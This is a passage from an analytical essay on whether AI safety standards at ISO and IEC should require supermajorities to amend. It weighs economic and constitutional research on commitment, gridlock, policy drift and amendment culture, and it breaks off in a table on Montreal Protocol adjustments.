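A standard that is hard to undo also helps those who have to invest in meeting it. Suppose a company can build a testing laboratory for €10 million, and will earn €15 million from it if the standard that requires the tests stays in force and nothing if the committee drops it. If the company thinks the standard has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, it expects to earn €7.5 million and won't build the laboratory. If it thinks the chance is 80 per cent, it expects to earn €12 million and will build it.

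Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which means that the best plan to announce is no longer the best plan when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a committee might announce a test that companies must pass in two years. If the companies expect a postponement, they won't prepare. Enforcing the test on schedule would then take many useful products off the market, so the committee postpones it. If the companies had believed the deadline, they would have prepared, and the committee would have had no reason to move it.

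Dal Bó, in *Supermajority voting rules*, analyses the same problem in monetary policy. A central bank does better if people believe its promise of low inflation, but it also has to respond to economic shocks that occur after people have formed their expectations. One earlier solution was to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Dal Bó shows that a committee with a well-chosen supermajority rule can behave like that banker. The rule's status quo bias makes the promise more credible, and the committee can still respond to some shocks. He also finds that people choosing the committee's rule by simple majority would choose a supermajority rule. A majority may therefore want to limit what later majorities can do.

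Dal Bó extends the argument to capital taxes and patents, where investors likewise need assurance that the government won't change the rules after they invest. The argument also applies fairly well to safety standards, although flexibility is more valuable when surprises are frequent, as they are in AI. Companies that have paid for a test also have a reason to keep it after it stops working.

A high threshold for amendment achieves little if there is an easier way around the rule. Japan's Public Finance Act forbids the government from borrowing to cover ordinary deficits, as Arawatari and Ono (2026) describe in *Optimal Supermajority Threshold for Suspending Fiscal Rules*. Parliament can suspend the ban by passing a special law with a simple majority. It has done so repeatedly, and the ban has largely lost its effect.

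In Arawatari and Ono's model, a governing party that may lose the next election borrows too much to fund its own priorities. A spending cap restrains it, but a party with enough seats can suspend the cap. They find that the best threshold for suspension is above a simple majority and below unanimity, and that it should be higher when the cap is looser. This result depends partly on giving more weight to the wishes of parties with more support, which favors letting popular governments suspend the cap. That weighting also lowers the best threshold as the parties' priorities move apart, so the model is weak evidence for raising thresholds on a divided committee.

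ISO and IEC have a gap similar to Japan's, since a simple majority can withdraw a standard that it could not amend. A majority that prefers a weak standard to none may not want to withdraw a strict one, but it can threaten to. Members who want strict tests would then have to accept a weaker text or risk losing the standard. The commitment argument therefore supports a high threshold for withdrawal too.

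### Voting in haste

People often learn more about a decision by waiting. For one person, the option to wait can only help, since they can always decline it. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, show that the option can hurt a group, and that requiring a larger majority can reduce the harm.

In the model, a group can adopt a project now, in the second period or never. In each period it is in force, the project costs every voter c and gives each a 50 per cent chance of receiving a benefit of 1. Voters know whether they would benefit now, but not whether they would later. In the basic version, adoption is irreversible.

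Suppose relaxing a safety standard gives a benefit of 1 to members whose companies happen to be well placed to use the freedom, but exposes everyone to an added risk equivalent to a loss of 0.8 per period. A member who would benefit now gains 0.2 in this period and expects to lose 0.3 in the next, for a total of −0.1, so that member would prefer the committee never to relax the standard. But under simple majority rule in a large committee, the change has about a 50 per cent chance of passing next time anyway, so waiting is worth about −0.15. The member therefore votes to relax the standard now, to secure the immediate gain. Under a high threshold, the change is unlikely to pass later, so waiting is worth about zero and the member votes against it.

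A high threshold can also speed up a good change. If the initial loss is 0.2 instead of 0.8, a member who doesn't benefit immediately would lose 0.2 in the first period and expect to gain 0.3 in the second, for a net gain of 0.1. Under simple majority rule, waiting is worth about 0.15, because the change may well pass later without the initial loss. The member therefore votes no. Under a high threshold, the member can't count on a second chance and votes yes. Members who benefit immediately also vote yes, and the change passes unanimously.

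Messner and Polborn find that when every value of c between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the best threshold is between 7/11 (63.6 per cent) and two thirds, apart from rounding to whole votes. Simple majority is the worst rule, below even unanimity, though it would be the best if the group had no option to wait. A supermajority is still best if the group can reverse its decision later, provided that reversal needs the same supermajority. The best threshold then lies between 7/11 and three quarters.

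This result strongly supports high thresholds, and it comes close to the two-thirds rule that many organisations use. But it depends on members being unsure what they will want later. Messner and Polborn say their model fits poorly where people know their future interests, as with job quotas that will benefit the same groups now and later. If preferences never change, simple majority is best again. Members of an AI committee may be unsure how a new kind of agent will behave, but many of them know whether their country's companies will want less testing next year.

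The model also assumes that members lose nothing in either period by doing nothing, which doesn't fit an outdated safety standard. Suppose every member loses 0.5 per period under the old text. A revision with a cost of 0.75 is then only 0.25 worse than keeping that text, before counting the revision's benefits. Messner and Polborn note that if every project had a cost of exactly 0.25, simple majority would be the best rule, with or without the option to wait. The case for a high threshold therefore weakens as the existing text gets worse.

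### Whether the existing text deserves protection

All these arguments depend on the status quo being worth keeping, or at least no worse than what would replace it. Supporters can point out that a standard had to win a large majority to come into force, so it probably didn't reflect only one side's preferences. They can add that a high threshold doesn't stop changes that benefit everyone, such as the repairs in Callander and Martin's model of decay.

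However, broad support at the start doesn't guarantee a good text. *The Optimal Majority with an Endogenous Status Quo* (2003) examines a legislature whose members vote strategically and can keep proposing new policies. When a change needs more than half of the votes, the first policy proposed is never defeated, so the outcome depends on who proposes first. Raising the threshold leaves the average outcome the same but makes extreme outcomes more likely. If this applies to AI standards, a high threshold makes the first draft especially important, and committees have to write it when they know least about the technology.

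High thresholds can also make a temporary mistake permanent. Take the nine members who prefer levels of strictness from 10 to 90, with the standard at 50 and the median member writing the proposals. Competitive pressure lowers everyone's preferred level by 15, the committee votes, and then the pressure passes and their preferences return to where they were:

- If five votes are enough, the standard falls to 35 and later returns to 50.
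- If a change needs seven, the standard stays at 50 throughout, because the pivotal voter for a laxer text still prefers 55.
- If it needs six, the pivotal voter prefers 45 under pressure and accepts a cut to 40. Afterwards only five members want a stricter text, so the standard stays at 40.

The seven-vote rule protects the standard as its supporters hope, but only if the pressure is weak enough. If the pressure lowered preferences by 25, the committee could cut the standard to 40 even under that rule, and could not raise it again. A committee that relies on a high threshold therefore has to guess in advance how strong the pressure will be.

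A threshold can also become harder to reach as a committee grows. Dixon and Holden (2009), in *Amending the Constitution*, argue that the US Constitution has become much harder to amend because the bodies that vote on amendments have grown, even though the required fractions are the same. Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of supporting an amendment, independently of the others. A committee of nine would reach two thirds about 25 per cent of the time, but a committee of 30 would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. National bodies influence one another, so the real difference is probably smaller. Still, if a committee chose two thirds when it was small, its standards may become harder to change than it intended as other countries join.

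## The case that hard-to-change standards fall behind

In the nine-member committee example, the drawback of a supermajority rule is fairly mild. If all nine members become more demanding at the same speed, the standard trails the median member by a constant gap. But that result depends on members knowing how a change would affect them and voting only on what it does today. Critics of high thresholds argue that members often reject changes they would have been glad to have, so the standard falls further behind than it does in the example.

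### Not knowing who will lose

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, ask why governments so often reject reforms that economists expect to make a country richer. They argue that voters may oppose a reform that would benefit most of them, because nobody can tell in advance who will gain.

Suppose the committee votes on a new test for AI agents. Four members' companies already run such tests, so each of these members is certain to gain 1. Of the other five, two will gain 1 and three will lose 1, depending on how well their companies adapt, but nobody knows which. Each of the five therefore has an expected gain of 2/5 − 3/5 = −0.2 and votes no. The change fails by five votes to four, although six of the nine members would have gained and the net gain would have been 3.

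The voters in this example are rational, and Fernandez and Rodrik assume they care only about the average outcome, so the result doesn't depend on caution. It holds even if everyone knows exactly how many winners there will be.

The change in the previous example fails even under simple majority rule, but a higher threshold lets fewer uncertain members defeat a change. In a group of nine, six members might be certain to gain 1, while the other three know only that one of them will gain 1 and two will lose 1. Each of those three expects to lose about 0.33, so they vote no. The change passes six to three under simple majority rule but fails under a seven-vote rule, even though seven members would have gained from it.

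Voters can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a change that most of them come to regret. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that this mistake is easier to correct, because people find out how the change affects them and can vote to repeal it. If they reject a good change, they never learn how it would have affected them, so they have no reason to vote differently next time.

Under a supermajority rule, both mistakes can last. Suppose one of nine members is certain to gain 3 from a change. Of the other eight, two will gain 3 and six will lose 0.5, but none of them knows in advance which group they are in. Each of the eight expects to gain 0.375, so all nine vote yes. Six then find that they have lost. They could restore the old text under simple majority rule, but not under a rule that requires seven votes.

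Fernandez and Rodrik developed the argument to explain trade policy. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policy. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the original article, offers another possible explanation for this shift, which is that a reform draws people into the activities that benefit from it. They will then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it beforehand had they known all its effects. Later support therefore doesn't prove that the early opponents were mistaken about their interests.

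The problem would disappear if the winners could compensate the others. In the first example, the four certain winners could each give up 0.3 and pay each of the five uncertain members 0.24. Those members would then expect to gain 0.04 and would vote yes. A standards committee has no money for such payments, though it could offer worried members a longer transition period.

### Refusing a change to protect a bargaining position

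Members may also block a change that they know would benefit them today, because the new text would become the status quo in every later dispute. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) gives the example of public spending. In a recession, both parties may want to spend more, but fiscal conservatives may still refuse because they expect the other party to veto a return to lower spending when the economy recovers.

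The same thing can happen with a safety standard. Suppose any change needs the consent of both a strict member and a lenient one. An incident this year has alarmed both, so the strict member values a tighter test at 3 and the lenient member values it at 1. Next year, when the alarm has passed, the strict member will still value the tighter test at 2, but the lenient member will value it at −2.

The lenient member votes against the tighter test, although both members would gain from it this year. If the test is adopted now, the strict member will refuse to remove it next year. If the old text stays, the lenient member can keep it next year by refusing to change it. Accepting the test now therefore means a gain of 1 this year and a loss of 2 next year for the lenient member, a total of 1 − 2 = −1.

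Today's choice matters less if the two members might agree next year, because they could then adopt whatever text they both wanted. If the probability of disagreement is p, the lenient member expects 1 − 2p from accepting and refuses if p is more than one half. A strict member can have the same reason to keep a test that is pointless now, if it would be hard to bring back when needed.

Over many periods this caution reinforces itself. If each side expects the other to refuse more often, the existing text is likely to last longer, so having the right one in force matters more. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, two voters prefer the same option on average, one of them only barely. Their preferences conflict 34 per cent of the time, but they vote for different options 77 per cent of the time. The published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), finds that patient voters can reach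 complete gridlock even if their preferences are almost identical.

Under simple majority rule, the median member decides both whether to tighten the standard and whether to loosen it. That member can reverse any change later, and so has no reason to oppose a change for fear of being stuck with it. Under a supermajority rule, the two decisions depend on different members, and the higher the threshold, the further apart their preferences are. A higher threshold therefore delays change both by requiring more members to agree and by making the members whose agreement matters more reluctant to give it. Dziuda and Loeper prove that if members' positions are spread symmetrically and the same shocks affect them all, their total welfare falls as the threshold rises.

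Their analysis also suggests that making a standard easy to tighten and hard to loosen could discourage a committee from tightening it at all. In another example, three voters choose repeatedly between two options, left and right. Under simple majority rule, left is in force 69 per cent of the time. The voters then switch to a rule intended to favour right, under which two votes can replace left but replacing right takes all three. If they voted only on their current preferences, left would be in force 55 per cent of the time. When they look ahead, it is in force 99.96 per cent of the time, because the voter whose support is needed to move right knows how hard it would be to move back.

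Messner and Polborn found almost the opposite, that a high threshold can stop members from rushing into bad changes. Their model assumes that voters have no idea whether they will benefit later, whereas Dziuda and Loeper's assumes that voters know one side will usually want more of something than the other. The second assumption seems closer to a committee in which some countries have large AI developers to protect and others mostly buy AI systems.

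The argument applies mainly to texts that stay in force until somebody replaces them. If the tighter test expired after a year, the lenient member could accept the gain of 1 without risking the later loss of 2. Dziuda and Loeper recommend expiry dates for this reason.

### Policy drift

Policy drift can weaken a standard without any vote. Hacker (2004) argues in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* that drift is often deliberate. Opponents who lack the votes to repeal a policy can still block updates and let it lose its effect.

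His clearest example is a 1974 American law on workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans that employers financed themselves from state regulation. At the time, independent insurers ran most plans and pooled medical risks across many firms. Companies rushed to set up their own plans, partly to escape regulation, and the exemption increasingly frustrated states that wanted to extend health coverage. To keep their advantage, the companies only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

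A safety standard that covers chatbots but not agents could create a similar exemption. Companies that move from chatbots to agents would no longer be covered, without having to persuade anyone to weaken the standard. If the committee later tried to extend it to agents, the companies would need only a blocking minority to prevent the change.

Hacker expects drift when a policy is hard to replace and hard to adapt from within. Officials with wide discretion can put an old text to new uses. By this reasoning, a high amendment threshold harms detailed standards most. An auditor can apply a requirement for "suitable testing" to a new kind of system, but can do little with a fixed list of questions written for chatbots.

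Galvin and Hacker (2020) add in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that blocking an update is generally much easier than passing one, and less visible, so critics who want to rouse public opposition have to explain what would have happened if the rules had kept up. Hacker and Pierson argue in *Stalemate State* that gridlock is not neutral, because a policy's effects keep changing while legislators do nothing.

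Drift doesn't always weaken a policy, and it can be temporary. Galvin and Hacker study four American cases. Drift narrowed the reach of labour law and health care policy but expanded welfare and disability insurance. It ended in major legislation on health care and welfare, but not on labour law or disability insurance. They chose only cases in which drift had occurred, so the comparison can't show how often it happens. It also can't isolate the effect of a supermajority rule, because two chambers, the presidential veto and party conflict also make American legislation hard to pass.

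Callander and Krehbiel isolate that effect in a two-period model of drift, where both pivotal voters must agree to any change. Between the periods, the outcome of the existing policy shifts up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability. Everyone sees the shift before voting again. Each member's loss is the square of the distance between the actual outcome and the one they want, so members prefer a steady outcome to one that moves around the same average.

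If the nine-member committee uses the six-vote rule and the standard is at 50, a shift of 10 in either direction leaves the level of protection at 40 or 60. Both are inside the core, so no correction can pass. The pivotal voter who prefers 40 loses 10² = 100 in the first period. In the second, that voter loses either nothing or 20² = 400, an average of 200, compared with 100 if the level had stayed at 50. The other eight members also each expect to lose 100 more than at a steady 50.

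Callander and Krehbiel also prove that members who can't agree on a correction can agree to let an agency make it. With these numbers, both pivotal voters would delegate the standard to any agency whose preferred level was between about 47.8 and 52.2. The supermajority rule then protects the agency, because a member who would gain from drift can't gather enough votes to overrule it. The model is therefore an argument against high thresholds mainly where only the committee can adjust the text.

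Its random shifts also fit AI imperfectly. If members expect growing capabilities to reduce a standard's protection by 10, they can write a stricter standard at the start, but they can't prepare this way for a kind of system they don't foresee.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the growing gap between technologies that develop ever faster and legal institutions that are, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often deadlocked, regulators struggle to revise old rules, and court cases take years. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none.

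The voting models leave out the time it takes to produce a text even when everyone agrees. In the nine-member example, faster change shortened the lag because the whole lag came from disagreement. But procedural delays, such as the ballots at ISO and IEC, last just as long when the technology speeds up. If members' preferences rose by 40 points a year instead of 10, they would move by about 14 points during the ballots instead of 3.5.

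The same delay leaves a standard further behind when capabilities grow exponentially. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubled every six months, it would grow 64-fold while a committee spent three years on a revision.

Voting thresholds explain only part of the pacing problem. A committee that decided by simple majority would still have to draft the text, consult on it and answer comments. A high threshold may lengthen that work, since the drafters have more members to satisfy. The pacing problem also includes technologies that have no rules yet, where a high threshold for adopting the first rules causes delay even if amendments are easy.

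### Whose votes count for more

Another objection is that supermajority rules are unfair. Schwartzberg, in *Counting the Many*, argues that they give more weight to the judgment of people who favour the existing text, and so fail to treat members with equal respect. Under a seven-vote rule, for example, three members who like a standard can block six who want to change it.

One of her examples is the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, which needed the approval of 38 states. It had reached 35 when the deadline passed in 1982, and seven more votes across three state senates would have ratified it. Another is a 2005 referendum on electoral reform in British Columbia. The proposal won 57.7 per cent of the vote and a majority in 77 of 79 districts, but failed because it needed 60 per cent of the vote.

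Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* replies to a formal version of the objection. Under May's theorem, simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that satisfies four conditions, including anonymity (treating every voter alike) and neutrality (treating both options alike). The article points out that a supermajority rule satisfies anonymity, because every vote has the same weight, and breaks only neutrality, by favouring the status quo.

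This is correct, but it is a weaker answer to the objection if the same members always benefit. When a standard is lax, a high amendment threshold favors the members who prefer lax standards, and everyone can usually see who they are. The threshold therefore serves safety only if the standard is already strict enough.

Buchanan and Tullock's claim that external costs fall to zero at unanimity has the same weakness, because members may still have to live with an old decision that harms them. In the nine-member committee, the member who prefers 90 could be stuck with a standard 40 points too lax under simple majority rule and 80 points too lax under unanimity. People who don't know what the status quo will be have a reason to prefer simple majority rule, because it limits how bad a text they can be stuck with.

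Schwartzberg allows some exceptions, such as juries and a narrow set of civil and political rights. A company's interest in cheaper testing is hard to count as one of those rights. *When Should the Majority Rule?* similarly notes that supermajority rules for legislation protect minorities' interests, though arguably not their rights.

Her argument from equal respect applies poorly to standards bodies, whose voters are mostly national organisations rather than citizens. At ISO, a small country has the same vote as a large one, so even simple majority rule wouldn't give people an equal say. Her practical warning, that a veto helps anyone strong enough to organise a minority, is more relevant. A veto can block new protections as easily as it preserves old ones. US senators used the filibuster, which forces a bill's supporters to find a supermajority, against civil rights legislation.

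### What defenders can reply

The best reply to the first two arguments is that serious danger changes how members vote. In the first example, the five uncertain members each expected to lose 0.2 from the new test. If the old text exposes every member to a loss of 0.5 that the new test would prevent, each of the five expects to gain 0.3, and the change passes unanimously. In the two-period example, if the incident is so alarming that the tighter test is worth 3 to the lenient member this year, that gain outweighs the expected loss of 2 next year, and the lenient member votes yes.

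Shared alarm can overcome even a high voting threshold, but it may come late. Fernandez and Rodrik observe that major trade liberalisations have nearly always come with a change of political regime or an economic crisis. If AI standards follow the same pattern, committees will mostly make large changes after something has gone badly wrong. If standards fall behind gradually, there may never be enough alarm to change them. A measure passed in a panic may also be badly designed, and the same threshold then makes it hard to change after the panic has passed.

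Defenders can also reply that a committee able to tighten a standard quickly can loosen it just as quickly. Schwartzberg lists this instability among the standard objections to majority rule. A later majority could restore a test that an earlier one had relaxed, but in the meantime a company might publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, and it can't take back the copies that others have made. A brief relaxation could therefore do permanent harm. But a delay could do the same harm if a company publishes a model's weights while a minority blocks a stricter test.

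## The case that the threshold matters less than habit and disagreement

Some researchers who compare constitutions doubt that the threshold strongly affects how often a text changes, an assumption shared by supporters and critics of supermajority rules. Constitutions are a good test because there are hundreds of them, with very different amendment rules and well-documented histories. If strict rules make little difference to constitutions, lowering the threshold for AI standards may do little to keep them up to date, and raising it may do little to protect them.

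### Amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, analysed up to 790 current and former constitutions to find out what predicts how often countries amend them. They tested the share of votes an amendment needs, how many bodies can propose one, how many must approve it, and whether it must pass in more than one parliamentary session. None of these rules had a statistically significant effect, though higher thresholds and multiple-session requirements were associated with more frequent amendment. Only the number of approving bodies had an estimated effect in the expected direction, with more approvers associated with fewer amendments.

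Ginsburg and Melton proposed that habit matters more than the threshold. They use "amendment culture" to mean a society's shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the subject and however strong the pressure for change. Under the same formal rule, politicians in one country might routinely update the constitution every few years, while those in another treat any change as a last resort.

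They found no international measure of such attitudes, so they inferred them from how often each country had amended its previous constitution. If a country amended its last constitution in 10 of the 40 years it was in force, its score is 0.25. This score predicted amendment rates better than the amendment rules did. Several later researchers took this as a reason to measure a constitution's entrenchment by its amendment rate and ignore its amendment rule.

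However, a low score may come from a strict rule. The constitutional lawyer Richard Albert points out in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* that the American score is based on the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, which nobody amended. An amendment to the Articles needed the consent of every state, so the score of zero is weak evidence of whether Americans of the time wanted amendments.

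Tsebelis makes a broader version of this objection in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter of his 2025 book *Changing the Rules*. When countries replace their constitution, the great majority of those that were already democracies keep an amendment rule about as strict as the old one, as does a smaller majority of those that moved from dictatorship to democracy. A similar amendment rate under both constitutions may therefore reflect a similar rule. But his comparison covers only countries that were democratic in 2013, while Ginsburg and Melton's goes much further back.

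Tsebelis also objects to the statistics. Ginsburg and Melton used the amendment rate under the previous constitution to help explain the current rate. Including the past rate can make other causes seem to disappear, because their effects are already part of it. To show this, Tsebelis simulated 100 countries in which three features of an amendment rule had true effects of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3, and the past rate had a true effect of 0.8. When he included the past rate in the analysis, the estimates were −0.58, 0.10 and −0.01 for the three features and 0.98 for the past rate.

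Ginsburg and Melton's results show the same pattern, in which the amendment rules seem not to matter and the past amendment rate seems to matter a lot. The simulation shows that their method could hide a real effect of the rules, but not that it did. The simulation also assumes that past amendments themselves strongly influence later ones, which Tsebelis doubts is true in real countries.

Tarabar and Young (2021), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, measured attitudes more directly, using survey-based scores of national culture developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede. They studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries and found higher amendment rates in countries whose people were more individualistic and more comfortable with uncertainty. Once they took these attitudes into account, the previous constitution's amendment rate no longer had a significant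 effect. This weakens Ginsburg and Melton's measure but supports their idea that attitudes matter. Tsebelis is unconvinced, arguing that individualism should affect taxes more directly than amendments, and should lower taxes. Yet among the 28 democracies he checked, the more individualistic ones collect more income tax.

### Measuring how strict a rule is

Tsebelis leaves dictatorships out of his own 2021 test on 94 democracies, because their rulers can ignore the amendment rule. His index of rigidity adds up the share of votes needed in each elected body that has to approve an amendment. In Greece, for example, two successive parliaments must approve it, with an election in between. One of them needs a three-fifths majority and the other a simple majority, so the score is

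3/5 + 1/2 = 1.10

A compulsory referendum adds 0.5. A second chamber adds less if the parties have similar shares of seats in both, since the same parties would then be voting twice. Germany requires two thirds in each chamber, which would come to 1.33 if Tsebelis counted them separately. The chambers differ by only 0.281 on his measure, so he multiplies 2/3 by 1.281 and gets 0.85. Smaller obstacles, such as a quorum, add 0.01 each, and an alternative route to amendment subtracts 0.01.

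The index is only a rough substitute for the size of the core, because it leaves out what politicians want, which varies by subject.

Tsebelis then calculates the share of democratic years in which each country passed at least one amendment. The average is 0.28, or about one year in every three and a half. The standardised coefficient on rigidity is −0.335, so a country one standard deviation stricter amends its constitution about a third of a standard deviation less often, on average. The p-value is 0.0003, so a relationship this strong would be very unlikely if rigidity and amendment were unrelated.

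Countries with more rigid constitutions amend them only somewhat less often. An increase of one standard deviation in rigidity, or 0.27 points on the index, goes with just over 0.06 fewer amendments a year. For an average country, that is the difference between an amendment every 3.6 years and one every 4.5 years. Replacing a simple majority with two thirds in a single chamber raises the index by only 0.17, which by the same arithmetic predicts about 0.04 fewer amendments a year, or one fewer every 25 years. Adding a referendum predicts a drop three times as large, but only because the index counts it as three times as big an obstacle.

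The square of the coefficient is 0.11, so differences in rigidity account for about 11 per cent of the variation in amendment frequency. Tsebelis's result is therefore good evidence that amendment rules have some effect, though they may still matter less than everything else combined.

### Why flexible rules don't guarantee amendments

Tsebelis calls flexibility a necessary but not sufficient condition for significant amendments, because a loose rule allows them but doesn't cause them. If he is right, countries with stricter rules should have fewer amendments on average and also differ less from one another in how many they have.

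Tsebelis uses a heteroskedastic regression, which estimates how both the average and the spread of results change with rigidity. Ordinary regression assumes that the spread is the same at every level of rigidity. He also asked country experts to rate amendments as fundamental, significant or insignificant. Between one and six experts replied for many of the countries, and he rated the other countries' amendments himself.

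This model fits the data better than one that assumes no relationship, and the improvement is clearer when he leaves out insignificant amendments (p < 0.001) than when he counts them all (p = 0.008). Most of the improvement comes from the change in the average for all amendments, but from the change in the spread for the important ones.

*Changing the Rules* extends the test to 103 democracies by including some slightly less democratic countries. The predicted changes here are for a rise of 0.5 in the index, equivalent to adding a referendum.

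| Amendments counted | Average per year | Predicted change per year | Do strict countries differ less from one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25 | −0.15 | Not clearly |
| Significant and fundamental | 0.12 | −0.08 | Yes |
| Fundamental only | 0.04 | −0.03 | Yes |

The predicted drop is roughly 60 to 65 per cent of the average in every row, so a strict rule seems to hold back fundamental amendments proportionally only slightly more than amendments in general. The rows differ mainly in their spread. An amendment rate can't fall below zero, so countries can't differ much where amendments are rare. Anything that made amendments rare would therefore narrow the spread, whether or not flexibility was a necessary condition for them.

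The book also repeats the test with stricter definitions of democracy. The link between rigidity and the average rate of all amendments remains significant each time. For the more important amendments, the link between rigidity and the average rate is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level under any definition stricter than the 2021 article's, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.09. The link between rigidity and a smaller spread remains significant. These samples contain only 35 to 83 countries, so the weaker results may just reflect a lack of data.

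### Parties and civic habits

If an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, a party with 70 per cent of the seats can pass it alone, but a party with 40 per cent has to persuade at least one rival. Mussel counts veto players in a way that reflects such differences, and finds that national constitutions with more veto players are less likely to change in a given legislative period, even after controlling for the amendment rule. US state constitutions show a similar pattern. When an amendment needs support from both parties, it is more likely to pass if the largest party has more seats.

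This is good evidence that political division matters as well as the rule. The threshold still matters, since it helps determine how many parties have to agree.

The evidence on civic habits is more mixed. Tsebelis also tested rigidity in 57 countries alongside political trust, group membership and civic activism (petitions, boycotts and protests). Only activism had a clear link with amendment, and only when he counted amendments of every kind. On that count, rigidity and activism together explained 20 per cent of the variation, compared with 8 per cent for rigidity combined with either trust or group membership. Tsebelis attributes the link mostly to petition signing, and he sees no good reason why petitions should lead to more amendments. The causation could also run the other way, if people sign petitions as part of campaigns for amendments.

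Tsebelis prefers comparisons within one country over time, because the amendment rule usually stays the same while people's behaviour changes. In the research he reviews, countries amend their constitutions more often in periods when civic life is stronger.

### Why constitutions can't settle the question

Countries may choose their amendment rules for reasons that also affect how often they amend. In a divided country, each group may insist on a strict rule because it fears the others. The country will then pass few amendments partly because it is divided, and a comparison with other countries will exaggerate the effect of the rule. A country used to broad agreement may instead accept a high threshold because it expects to reach it easily. A comparison would then understate the effect of the rule, which could help explain why Ginsburg and Melton found more frequent amendment under higher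 thresholds.

The best way to separate the effect of rules from that of habits would be to study countries that changed their amendment rule while their politics stayed much the same. Few have done so, because most countries keep a similar rule even when they replace the whole constitution. This persistence weakens Ginsburg and Melton's measure of culture, but also makes it hard for Tsebelis to show that the rule itself is responsible.

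The choice of index matters too. Tsebelis's scores correlate at 0.78 with an earlier index by Rasch and Congleton, across the 17 countries that both cover, but at only 0.09 with Ginsburg and Melton's index, across 66 countries. One reason indices disagree is that some measure thresholds and others count approving bodies. The drafters of constitutions often treat the two as substitutes. In Tsebelis's sample, 89 per cent of the democracies that need only one body's approval require at least two thirds of the votes, compared with 52 per cent of those that need the approval of three bodies. A ranking by threshold alone would therefore treat many countries with three approving bodies as flexible. This doesn't explain Ginsburg and Melton's result, because they counted the approving bodies separately.

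The length of a constitution also matters. Tsebelis found in earlier work that countries revise long constitutions more often than their amendment rules would suggest, probably because a longer text has more provisions that can go out of date. His regression on 94 democracies does not account for length, so it understates the effect of rigidity if long constitutions tend to have strict rules and overstates it if they tend to have loose ones.

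### From constitutions to technical committees

The idea that a loose rule allows change without causing it applies well to standards. If ISO and IEC let a simple majority approve revisions, three or four countries on a small committee could no longer hold up an AI safety standard that all the other members wanted to update. But someone would still have to write the new text, and most members would have to want it.

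The size of the effect doesn't carry over from constitutions to AI standards. A year's delay matters little to most constitutions, but several generations of AI systems may appear in that time. Countries that can't amend their constitutions can also adapt in other ways, for example by passing ordinary laws or relying on courts to reinterpret the text. A standards committee has fewer alternatives, since it can't use a specification to override an existing standard.

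Habit may matter more in committees than in parliaments. At ISO and IEC, the chair has to judge that a draft has consensus before any ballot. If committees nearly always work towards broad agreement, most drafts will either pass easily or never reach a vote, and the exact threshold will seldom decide anything. However, the habit may depend on the threshold. Members who know that a quarter of the votes can defeat a draft have reason to settle objections early, and they might stop doing so if a simple majority were enough to pass it.

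Disagreement also takes a different form, because technical committees have no political parties. Members may instead divide over which companies a text would benefit. The economist Timothy Simcoe has found that such commercial conflict slows internet standards committees.

Since ISO and IEC apply the same voting conditions to all their committees, the threshold can't explain why some committees revise their standards faster than others. Comparing them could show how much habit, disagreement and subject matter contribute. To measure the effect of the threshold, a researcher would need a body that changed it while keeping the same members and subjects, and ideally a similar body that left its threshold alone. The recent reform at CEN and CENELEC doesn't qualify, because it changed whose votes prevail in EU-requested work but not the share of votes that a draft needs.

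Comparing standards bodies would be less reliable, because there are few of them. Albert argues that unwritten norms can speed up amendment, redirect it or prevent it, so ranking countries by their written rules is hardly worthwhile. Tsebelis replies that such norms average out over many countries if they are unrelated to the written rules. In his simulation, unwritten norms vary more than the written rules do, and the true effect of the written rules is −0.6. He estimates it at −0.62 with 100 countries but at −1.55 with ten. A comparison of ten standards bodies could be as far off.

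Ballot results would provide more direct evidence. A researcher could count the drafts that won more than half of the votes but failed to reach the threshold. A large number would show that the threshold was blocking changes most voters wanted. A small number would be harder to interpret, because members may abandon or weaken proposals they expect to lose before those proposals reach a ballot.

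## The case for different amendment rules for different parts of a standard

The provisions of a standard go out of date at different speeds, but people who argue for rigid or flexible standards usually assume one amendment rule for the whole text. A requirement that companies test their systems before release could stay useful for decades, while a list of questions for testing chatbots might last a year. A standards body could therefore set a high threshold for amending aims and procedures, and an easier route for amending numerical limits, test methods and lists. Drafters of treaties and laws have done this for decades, and their record shows how much time the easier routes save.

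### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits the production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can change it in two ways. An amendment can add a chemical or a new kind of obligation, but it binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification often requires a parliament's approval. An adjustment changes the limits or timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, and no country has to ratify it.

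The *Montreal Protocol* sets out how an adjustment works:

- The parties periodically assess the existing limits in the light of new scientific and technical evidence.
- The secretariat sends any proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
- The parties try to reach consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment as a last resort.
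- The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice, under the rule quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

An adjustment can be as small as one number. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records that in December 1995 the parties lowered a number from 3.1 to 2.8 in the formula that caps HCFCs, a group of less harmful substitutes. The new limits took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

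At three meetings in the 1990s, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment:

| Meeting | Adjustments took effect | Amendment took effect |
|---|---|---|
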